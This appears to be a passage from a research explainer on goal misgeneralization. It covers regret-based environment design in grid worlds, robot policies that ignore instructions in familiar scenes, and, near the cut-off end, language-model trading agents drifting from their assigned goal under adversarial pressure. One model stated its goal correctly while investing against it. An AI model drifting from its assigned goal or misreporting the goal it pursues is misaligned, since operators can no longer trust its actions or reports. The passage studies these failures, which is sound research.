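The first theorem is about average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. A share α of the training levels are distinguishing levels, in which some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than C. In the other training levels, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. After training, the share of distinguishing levels rises to β. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the margin is optimal for the proxy in the new levels and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC.

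The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level. In distinguishing levels, it does so in a way that loses more than C but at most 1. It loses nothing in the other training levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the margin. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average after training.

This shows that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not how likely that is. The theorem leaves out inductive bias, a network's tendency to learn some policies more readily than others.

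By the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best average return on every distribution of levels, including whatever the agent meets after training. This requires finitely many levels, an adversary that can choose any level the agent will later face, and an agent that can observe everything that distinguishes one level from another. The adversary must also find the levels with the highest regret, but if it falls short of the maximum regret by up to η, the guarantee only loosens from ε to ε + η.

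Because the agent can observe the level, a single policy can act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. This proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so nobody has to know what it is.

However, the second theorem requires much more of training than the first. Mouse A's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, but to bring its worst-case regret within 0.01 of zero, it would have to come within 0.01 of the best return in every maze. The researchers also prove the converse, that only policies meeting this condition do nearly as well as possible on every distribution. Achieving this robustness in practice therefore depends on whether training can produce a policy that meets the condition.

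The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. The mouse's best option is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. Since the worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5, the objective gives the mouse no reason to reduce its regret below that in any other level. In a maze with the cheese in plain view, it could still run to the corner half the time. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that the adversary then selects only levels where regret can't fall any further, and learning stagnates. They propose a refined objective that also requires good behaviour in the remaining levels, and an algorithm that kept learning in their experiments after ordinary minimax-regret training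 had stalled.

### How a program finds high-regret levels

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods in which one program chooses levels while another learns to act in them. Dennis and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with an algorithm called PAIRED, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes as a game between a level generator and two agents. The generator is trained to maximize the first agent's estimated regret, which is the second agent's return minus the first's. An impossible level produces no estimated regret, because both agents score zero. But training a second agent takes a lot of computation, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

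An adversary that looked only for low returns would favour impossible levels. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models generate both environments and policies, defines this simpler approach as maximising the return in the worst level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested it in a maze world. In most runs, about 80% of the adversary's levels had no path to the cheese, compared with about 18% of the levels from the usual generator. The agents performed badly even in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

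The main experiments compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomization draws new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training, and so trains the agent to maximize average return. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels, runs the agent on them without training it, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. ACCEL does the same, but also copies the levels it has just used for training, makes 12 random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and stores the copies with high estimated regret.

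Both regret-based methods need an estimate of regret. A practical estimate, called max-latest, takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts its latest average return there. The researchers also used an "oracle" that calculates the best achievable return exactly. In the simplest maze, this requires only finding the shortest path to the cheese, but with keys and chests the program compares 21,600 orders of collection. Nobody could calculate the best return exactly in a complicated environment, so the oracle stands in for better estimators that people might develop later.

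### Results in three grid worlds

In the first world, the cheese is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in the maze in distinguishing ones. The second world contains cheese and a dish, which share a square in ordinary levels and are usually apart in distinguishing ones. Reaching either ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward. The third world is the keys and chests game, with many chests in ordinary levels and many keys in distinguishing ones. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

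With domain randomization, agents learned the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner and keys worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. Below these thresholds, agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. Because the thresholds vary between environments, the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

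The regret-based methods generally did better. In the corner world, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. ACCEL with the oracle was highly robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. With the settings used, ACCEL draws about 1.6 million new levels during a run in either cheese world. At a share of 1 in 100,000, only about 16 of those would be distinguishing, so ACCEL must have multiplied a few useful levels by storing and copying them.

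Prioritized replay with max-latest estimates was generally the least robust combination. Prioritized replay can reuse a rare level but can't make variations of it. Even with the better methods, some agents failed to reach the cheese when the researchers moved it to certain places in a single maze.

The failure was more serious in the keys and chests world, where ACCEL with max-latest estimates did worse than domain randomization. Suppose that in a level with many keys the best possible return is 2.9, the agent averages 2.0, and its luckiest attempt earned 2.1. The true regret is 0.9, but the estimate is only 0.1. In a level with many chests, lucky attempts are more common. If the agent averages 2.6 and once earned 2.9, the estimate is 0.3, so the adversary prioritizes this less useful level. The faulty estimates hurt ACCEL more than prioritized replay, probably because ACCEL also fills its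 store with copies of the levels they score highly.

Another experiment tested the effect of inductive bias, which the first theorem leaves out. In the dish world, the agent's input normally included six identical grids marking the dish and one marking the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers used one grid for each, every method was somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Rare distinguishing levels are therefore a risk mainly when the proxy is also easier to learn than the intended goal, which a designer may not be able to tell in advance.

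### What the method needs

The adversary can use only levels that it can reach. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never moved the cheese or altered the number of keys, so it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and it failed when the underlying distribution contained none. When the researchers let the changes place the cheese at random, ACCEL taught the right goal even from such a distribution. This requires the designer to know that the cheese's position can vary, but not that the agent has learned to rely on it.

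Sometimes no available training environment separates the intended goal from a wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. It applies this result to a system trained on an evaluator's judgements of its honesty. If the evaluator is right in every training case, being honest and predicting the evaluator earn the same reward, so no selection of those cases could tell the two goals apart. The system may learn to predict the evaluator, and the two goals would call for different behavior once the evaluator made a mistake.

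The reward must also be correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds, which are often the ones a designer thought about least. Suppose an office robot's reward doesn't penalize driving through wet paint. A robot that takes the shortest route through the paint has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting levels with paint. The researchers argue that more capable AI systems should make more capable adversaries. That would help find rare levels but not a missing penalty, because regret is the shortfall against the reward as written. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses the separate problem of a reward that only approximates what people want.

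Even with a correct reward, regret does not measure harm, an objection that Marklund and colleagues also make to the definition of hackable rewards. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that earns 0.2 where 1 was possible has a regret of 0.8, while one that earns −0.1 where 0.5 was possible has a regret of 0.6. The adversary would concentrate on the first case, although only the second agent made things worse than doing nothing.

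The keys and chests failure also reflects a wider problem with estimating regret. If a mouse always runs to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a certain maze, its best and latest returns there are both zero. The max-latest estimate is then zero too, so it misses the mazes that would correct a thoroughly wrong goal. The estimate is useful only if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by chance. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites evidence that when rewards are rare, regret estimates are noisy and only weakly related to how often the agent succeeds.

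Some methods replace regret with "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. Learnability is highest when p is 50%. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to select levels that an agent solves only some of the time. But learnability is zero for any level the agent never solves, even if the level is solvable, so selecting levels this way could miss a consistently wrong goal in the same way as max-latest.

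Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, and a generator that receives more frequent feedback while it builds a level. Together these outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, so we don't yet know whether the new estimate would also find the levels that expose a proxy goal.

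### Adding varied levels directly

A designer who already suspects the proxy can use domain randomization, which is simpler. It worked in all three grid worlds once distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the cheese worlds, it took about 40 minutes per run, compared with about 80 for the regret-based methods, which spend extra time running the agent to estimate regret.

Training for longer helps less than using regret-based methods. In the dish world, with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomization gradually learned the right goal after more than 200 million steps. With rarer levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match most regret-based methods at 200 million. This fits the first theorem, since longer training reduces ε, but only a very small ε would rule out a proxy that almost never loses reward.

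The type of variety also matters. In one experiment, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, and the researchers tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with domain randomization did poorly for every region size. The regret-based methods selected the distinguishing levels more often, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese throughout the maze. A few imperfect examples can therefore be enough if the agent trains on them often.

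Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose another way to stop common cases from outweighing rare ones. In their example, a self-driving car learns to imitate human drivers. Its average score can improve even if it responds worse to a rare hazard, because it predicts slightly better where people drive on a wide road. They would replace the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own situations, measure of loss and threshold for acceptable loss. Once the car imitates ordinary driving well enough, further improvement there can't compensate for hitting obstacles.

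They also show how to check whether success on the training requirements extends to new ones. For each requirement, they square the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, then compare the average for new requirements with the average for the training ones. Their simplest method estimates this difference to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples of each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements. The method works for any kind of model, but the new requirements must be drawn independently from the same population, which someone has to supply. An adversary can find a hazard that nobody thought of if its level generator can produce one, but a list of requirements contains only what people or their tools have written down.

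## Robots that do the familiar task instead of the requested one

Ambiguous training data also affects robots that take written instructions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a goal-conditioned robot policy π(a|v,ℓ) that maps camera images v and a sentence ℓ, which states the goal, to movements a. If each scene in the training data comes with only one task, the policy can learn to choose the task from the scene and ignore the sentence. This failure becomes visible only when someone asks for a different task.

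Most of these policies learned mainly by imitation. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate text to images, and train it further to copy recorded demonstrations. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterAlign* that a demonstration shows what to do but never which movements would be wrong for the same instruction. Correct demonstrations play the same role here as the correct reward in the maze experiments.

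### How a scene gives the task away

People often collect robot demonstrations by repeating one task many times in one setting. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the consequence with Bayes' rule:

π(a|v,ℓ) = p(a|v) × p(ℓ|a,v) / p(ℓ|v).

The first factor is how likely an action is in this scene regardless of the sentence, and the fraction adjusts that probability for the sentence. Suppose half of the demonstrations in a kitchen put a bowl in the drawer and the other half put it on the stove, each with a matching sentence. Before accounting for the sentence, a move towards the drawer has a probability of 0.5. With the drawer sentence, the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2, so the probability rises to 1. If every demonstration in the kitchen uses the drawer, the fraction is 1/1, so the sentence does not change the probability.

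The instruction can add at most H(ℓ|v) bits of information, the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the scene v. This is 0 bits if each scene has only one task and about 3.3 bits if each has ten equally common tasks.

Lian and colleagues tested the idea by training a VLA without language instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the result depended on how many tasks shared a scene. In the three suites where each scene has a single task, the model without instructions scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0%, always within 8 percentage points of the ordinary model. In the fourth suite, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, and it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary model.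 A robot that always did the same one of those ten tasks would score at most 10%.

High scores on the first three suites are therefore weak evidence that a policy uses the sentence. But these results don't show that the ordinary model ignores it, since a model that receives both the sentence and the scene may rely on either one. Finding out which one it uses requires a test in which the two indicate different tasks.

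### Asking for a different task in a familiar scene

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a test, called LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but assigns 50 new tasks, all feasible. Some involve objects that were only part of the background in training, and others involve objects the robot did not see during fine-tuning on LIBERO.

The researchers recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object, how often the robot completed the requested task, and how often it did the task it had learned in that scene. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials, completed the requested task in 13.2%, and completed the learned task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the learned task in 78.6%.

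Robots do the familiar task only partly because they can't do the requested one. In one suite, Fang and colleagues removed the familiar task's object from the scenes and repeated the same requests. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it could do many of the tasks it had failed, although fewer objects on the table also make a lucky choice more likely.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took instructions of the form "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" and replaced only the name of the object with that of another object in the scene. The robot could see and reach every alternative, and in the simulated tests every alternative also appeared in its training data. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict future camera images, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

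| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
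| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The "went for" columns count committed attempts, including those that failed. In 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, the robots went for the original object although the instruction named another. The physical robots did nearly the same in six real scenes. In LIBERO-CF's suite of alternative objects, π0.5 touched the requested object in only 11.4% of trials. Two research groups therefore found similar behaviour with separately designed tests.

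### What the network does with the sentence

The instruction does affect these networks. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 a random, unrelated sentence, its success rate on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

The network also encodes which object the instruction names. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activations, on the activations at the positions of the instruction's words. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not erase the name. But the instructions differed only in that name, so a probe could succeed by recognising the word, even if the network had never connected it to anything in the picture. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge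 that a probe also cannot show that the network uses the information.

Jiang and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network's input draws on another. By their measure, the instruction contributed 25.6% to 27.9% of what π0.5's movement generator drew on in LIBERO, and 9.7% with the physical robot. Camera images or the robot's own state contributed more. A small share can still have a large effect, since a single word can determine where the arm should go. In one example, they changed the requested object from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce. This matches the robot's behaviour but doesn't show that the misplaced attention caused it.

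Interventions provide stronger evidence, as they did for the maze agent's cheese channels. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, replaced the internal state that π0.5's movement generator takes as input with the state from a different task. The arm ended up nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, and in none of 200 without the replacement, though it never completed the other task. The substitute state came from a different picture as well as a different sentence, so in a second test they changed only the sentence. The predicted movement shifted more towards the demonstrated path for the new sentence than towards the paths for other tasks.

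Chen and colleagues also ran 381 trials with changed instructions or object positions. In 69% of them, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour, and in 27% it followed the change at least approximately. Some changed instructions made the robot do a learned task that was neither the original nor the requested one. They conclude that π0.5 uses the instruction to select a familiar movement and uses vision only to adjust it. In nine trials, they swapped the positions of two objects and then shifted them by 10 cm. Each time, the robot tracked the wrong object to its shifted position.

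Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished two routes by which the instruction affects the movements of the robot policy π0.5. On the image route, the object's name affects how the network processes the picture, and the movement generator uses the processed picture. On the direct route, the movement generator uses the instruction itself. The researchers moved the requested object away from its usual place and blocked one route at a time. The unmodified policy reached the object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64.

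The image route therefore helps the arm find the object, while the direct route pulls the arm back to where the object used to be. When the researchers blocked the direct route but left objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached them in 199 of 200 attempts. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the conflict, because both routes send the arm to the same place.

Zhang and colleagues found that when π0.5 was asked for a different object, it usually went to the place where that object had stood in the scene it appeared in during training. This is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' observation that π0.5 went for the current scene's original object. Both could be right if the original object often occupies the place where the requested one stood in training, since the robot would then grasp the original object in either case. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies instead went to the current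 scene's usual spot despite the changed instruction, so for them the scene worked as an implicit goal input of the kind that Dorn and colleagues proposed.

### Amplifying the effect of the sentence

Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, leaves the trained policy unchanged. While the robot is working, a program computes one movement with the sentence, a_cond, and another without it, a_uncond. The robot then carries out

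a = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. A larger ω exaggerates whatever difference the sentence makes.

Suppose a familiar bowl is to the right of the gripper and the requested mug is to the left. Without an instruction, the policy moves the gripper 4 cm to the right (−4). When asked for the mug, it moves the gripper 1 cm to the right (−1). With ω = 1.5, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = +0.5, so the gripper moves slightly towards the mug. If the instruction made no difference, both movements would be −4 and no value of ω would help. If the instructed movement were already right, exaggerating the difference could make the gripper overshoot. Fang and colleagues found that the robot handled objects less accurately when ω was too large. They used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

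The simplest way to obtain a_uncond is to run the same policy without an instruction. Fang and colleagues also trained a separate policy on images alone, and this worked better. The table shows π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF.

| Method | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, same policy without the sentence | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
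| Guidance, separate image-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Even the best version failed at the requested task in 78.3% of trials, and it still completed the old task more often. Success at the old task fell by 24.7 percentage points, but success at the requested task rose by only 8.5, so in many trials the robot stopped doing the old task without completing the requested one. Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. On physical robots, the image-only version raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points, with ten trials per instruction. It nearly doubled the memory required and increased the time to compute each set of movements from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

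Zhang and colleagues object that the difference a_cond − a_uncond combines the effects of both routes. Suppose someone has moved the mug, and the policy would make no sideways movement without a sentence. The image route adds +2 towards the mug, and the direct route adds −3 towards its old place. If the effects simply add up, the ordinary movement is −1. Guidance with ω = 1.5 makes it −1.5, which takes the gripper further from the mug. Zhang and colleagues instead measure each effect separately by blocking its route, and compute

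ṽ = v + a v_g − b v_d.

Here v is the ordinary prediction, v_g is the effect of the image route and v_d is the effect of the direct route. With a = b = 1, the example gives −1 + 2 + 3 = +4. The program applies the formula at each small step as π0.5 turns random noise into a movement. On simulated tasks with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. These tasks test whether the robot can find a moved object, not whether it follows a new request, so the gain is not directly comparable with the one on LIBERO-CF.

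### Training a policy to need the sentence

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, changes the training. It adds 64 extra inputs, called latent action queries, which collect information for the movement generator. Each demonstration passes through the network in two arrangements. In one, the queries come before the sentence and can read only the image. In the other, they come after the sentence and can read both. Training minimises

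L = 0.7 L_both + 0.3 L_image − 0.1 R, where R = log p(ℓ|v,q) − log p(ℓ|v).

L_both and L_image are the errors in copying the demonstrated movement with and without the sentence. R measures how much better the network can predict the sentence from the image and the queries q than from the image alone. If the queries raise the probability of the sentence from 0.5 to 0.8, R is log 1.6, or about 0.47. This is meant to make the information used for movements reflect the instruction as well as the scene.

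It isn't clear that the method works for this reason. The queries in R come from the first arrangement, where they depend only on the image, so they can't contain any information about the sentence that the image lacks. If the scene fully determines the sentence, an accurate p(ℓ|v) is 1, so R can't rise above zero.

But the method did improve performance. On simulated tasks that looked different from the training data, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and the extra queries accounted for only 2.3 points of the gain. On RoboCasa it rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. In 9 of 30 trials, a physical robot picked up and placed a block of a colour absent from its demonstrations, compared with 2 of 30 for the baseline. Most of these tests measure ordinary success, so they provide little evidence about how the method handles requests that conflict with a familiar scene.

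Lian and colleagues call collecting more ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution. Fang and colleagues tried something similar with a physical robot. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and on zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. They tested four of the alternatives ten times each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with guidance |
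|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A few examples that contradict the usual pairing can therefore help considerably, as they did in CoinRun. Guidance helped further at every level, although there were few trials.

Chen and colleagues varied the scene instead of the request. They trained the policy on pairs of demonstrations with the same request but with objects in different places, so that each demonstration required a different movement. With 400 demonstrations for each policy, this raised a physical robot's success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. But the robot must be able to see which movement is right. In an early version, they mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. Success on the ordinary tasks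 fell from 94% to 24%.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction fixed and changed the picture. A VLA trained in the ordinary way moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the matching picture, but in only 35% with a picture from a movement in the opposite direction. They therefore removed the images from an early stage of training, so that the policy had to learn from sentences, the robot's own state and movements. Combining this image-free data with ordinary data raised success on real tasks by up to 45 percentage points over a policy without the early training. A robot can learn what "move left" means without images, but to choose between two sauces it must still connect a name with what it sees.

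### A wrong goal or a weak grasp of language

π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF satisfy the inequality for goal misgeneralization, since it completed the old task far more often than the one requested. It also seems to meet Shah and colleagues' condition about capabilities. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, adding two demonstrations of each alternative raised the robot's successes from 3 to 22 out of 40, which suggests that it had most of the necessary skills already. Learning by imitation doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization either, as the Gopher example showed.

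Other evidence points to a weak grasp of language. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) cites research in which rewording the instructions substantially lowered success on LIBERO-Goal, although the tasks stayed the same. Rewording shouldn't matter to a policy that connects a sentence's meaning with the scene. However, Kondoh and colleagues report 95% success for π0.5 on reworded instructions in that suite, so the effect probably depends on the policy and the wording.

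Some policies also seem unable to find the named object. π0, an earlier model related to π0.5, never reached the requested object after Zhang and colleagues moved it, whichever route they blocked. Its attention had stopped following named objects during general training on robot data, before fine-tuning on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of trials even after Fang and colleagues removed the familiar one. These are closer to failures of capability, and they may explain why guidance raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-CF only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

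Both explanations can also apply to the same policy, because fine-tuning on ambiguous data may weaken its language abilities while it learns the shortcut. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute the failure to fine-tuning that degrades what the underlying vision-language model had learned. They report improving instruction following by more than 55% with the same data, using a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect its error. If so, ambiguous data don't make the shortcut inevitable.

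Goal misgeneralization better describes many of π0.5's failures, since the model can often do the requested task when no familiar task competes with it. For π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a lost connection between words and objects seems to explain more of the failures.

### Reinforcement learning on new requests

With reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on the request, so a robot that does the old task when someone asks for a new one earns nothing. This helps only if the same scene comes with different requests. If each scene has only one task, a robot that ignores the request still earns full reward, just as the mouse did by running to the corner.

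A practical obstacle is that a robot that nearly always does the old task hardly ever earns a reward for the new one. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same request and scores each one by

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Here Rᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the robot learns nothing from them.

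*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) addresses this with hindsight relabelling. A vision-language model takes a video of a failed attempt and generates a description of what the robot achieved. If someone asked for a green container in the bowl and the robot put the tape there, the new instruction becomes "put the tape in the bowl". The model then labels every attempt in the group as a success or failure under this instruction. If three of eight now count as successes, they score about +1.3 and the others about −0.8. This trains the robot to connect the movement with the new instruction. The model can also report that the robot achieved nothing or that the outcome is unclear, which limits false successes.

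A physical robot trained this way went from 0% to 56% success within 160 attempts, while ordinary GRPO reached 22%. In simulation, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. However, the simulation used the same changed tasks for training and evaluation. The gains show that reinforcement learning can teach a robot a new task in a familiar scene, but not that the robot would follow a request it wasn't trained on.

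CounterAlign, a method by Kondoh and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning on recorded movements, without new attempts by the robot. It pairs these movements with sentences from other tasks to create examples of mismatches. One classifier learns to recognise the mismatches, and another learns to distinguish the policy's movements from an expert's. Their combined scores provide the reward. Some of the created pairs may actually match, since reaching for a drawer is a correct first move both for opening it and for putting something inside. The researchers therefore leave out sentences that are too similar, and when they change both the sentence and the movement, they treat the pair as unlabelled instead of wrong.

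CounterAlign was tested on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered objects, positions and instructions. Averaged over the four suites, the policy trained with CounterAlign succeeded on 41% of changed tasks, compared with about 25% for π0.5, and on 41% of tasks with moved objects, compared with about 27%. When only the objects' appearance changed, it did worse than π0.5, succeeding 81% of the time compared with about 86%.

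## Language-model agents with competing goals

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs for searching files or buying shares, so that it can act over many steps. A robot like those in the LIBERO tests has one sentence to follow, but a language-model agent may be given thousands of words, and several passages could count as its goal. On long tasks this can lead to goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal. The two studies of drift described below tested models that were no longer being trained, so the changes in behaviour came from the text they were given. A third study used reinforcement learning to train a model whose instructions and rewards conflicted.

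### How a goal reaches a language-model agent

Unlike the office robot, a language model has no separate input for its goal. It receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its policy has the form

π(a|c), with c = (system prompt, user messages, tool results, the agent's own earlier outputs).

The sequence c is called the context. It includes the developer's system prompt, which usually sets the agent's role and main goal. Users make requests that may add to this goal or conflict with it. Tool results add emails, documents and news, whose authors may have other goals. The agent's earlier actions also stay in the context and suggest what it is supposed to do. Training adds tendencies that are stored in the network's weights, not in the context. For example, developers train many models to be helpful, harmless and honest.

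Labels in the context mark which text came from the developer and which from the user, but a model has to learn to treat the two kinds of text differently. Some developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user. Because this behavior is learned, an email can still affect the agent much as a new goal would, like the open blinds that sent the robot to the mat. One advantage of words over a target square is that they can express a goal with several stages, such as "make money until the fund is worth $5 billion, then cut emissions".

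### Profit against emissions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of investments at a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Each quarter, the agent receives a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It can look up each company's emissions, then buy and sell. In one example quarter, companies with high emissions had forecasts of 8% to 11% growth per quarter and those that absorb carbon had forecasts of 0.6% to 1.7%, so the agent couldn't serve both goals with the same purchase.

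The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt. The weak version only states the goal. The strong version adds that this is the agent's only goal, and that the agent should spend its whole quarterly budget on it and ignore the other goal.

They then applied what they call adversarial pressure. The agent read complaints from investors and staff, unrelated technical questions meant to distract it, and news about rival funds that did better by pursuing the other goal. If it started to drift from its goal, it also read articles praising the fund's new direction. An agent told to minimise emissions might get an email from a pension fund saying that low returns were harming retirees. None of the messages told the agent to change its goal. About every fifth quarter, the fund's management wrote that no investments were available, partly to show that management was present and could change the strategy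 itself.

To score drift, let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks matching its assigned goal. The researchers measured φ_b in a baseline run without pressure and φ_e in a run with it. The score is

GD = φ_b − φ_e,

or 0 if this is negative. If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Money that it leaves in cash counts as drift too. The score is cumulative, so it responds slowly to a late change. With equal budgets and a perfect baseline, an agent that invests correctly for 15 quarters and wrongly for the next 15 scores only 0.5.

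All four models drifted under the weak prompt. With profit as the assigned goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 after 30 quarters, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With low emissions as the goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The strong prompt significantly reduced and nearly eliminated drift for every model and both goals.

A harder test required the agent to change goals partway through. Its final goal was low emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund managed $5 billion. The agent had to check the fund's value itself to know when to switch. The researchers set the switch in advance to come after 2 to 64 quarters, and made sure the agent had more than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks by then. They added a second score for inaction, which compares the share of high-emission stocks in the agent's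 final portfolio with the share in its baseline.

Arike and colleagues used strong prompts in this test, yet most of the models drifted more as the first phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when not under pressure, almost always bought the right stocks but left more of its old ones unsold as the first phase grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, and it left only a few old holdings unsold, even though the longest first phase filled about 90,000 tokens.

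At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. The answers largely matched the scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal. In one run, GPT-4o described its goal, then noticed that it still held high-emission stocks and planned to sell them. But Claude 3.5 Haiku once described both phases correctly and added that it was now choosing investments purely for growth, so an agent can repeat its assigned goal without acting on it.

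### Continuing a drifted record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. They included GPT-4o mini for comparison. They also changed the score to

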